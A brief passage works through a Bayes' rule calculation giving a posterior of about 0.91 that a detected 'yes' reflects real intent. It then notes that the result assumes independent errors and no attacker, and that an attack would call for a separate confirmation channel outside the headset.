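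(0.001 × 0.98 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.005 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

That assumes that errors are independent and that there is no attacker. If an attack were possible, the "yes" would be good evidence of intent only when it came through a channel separate from the headset.
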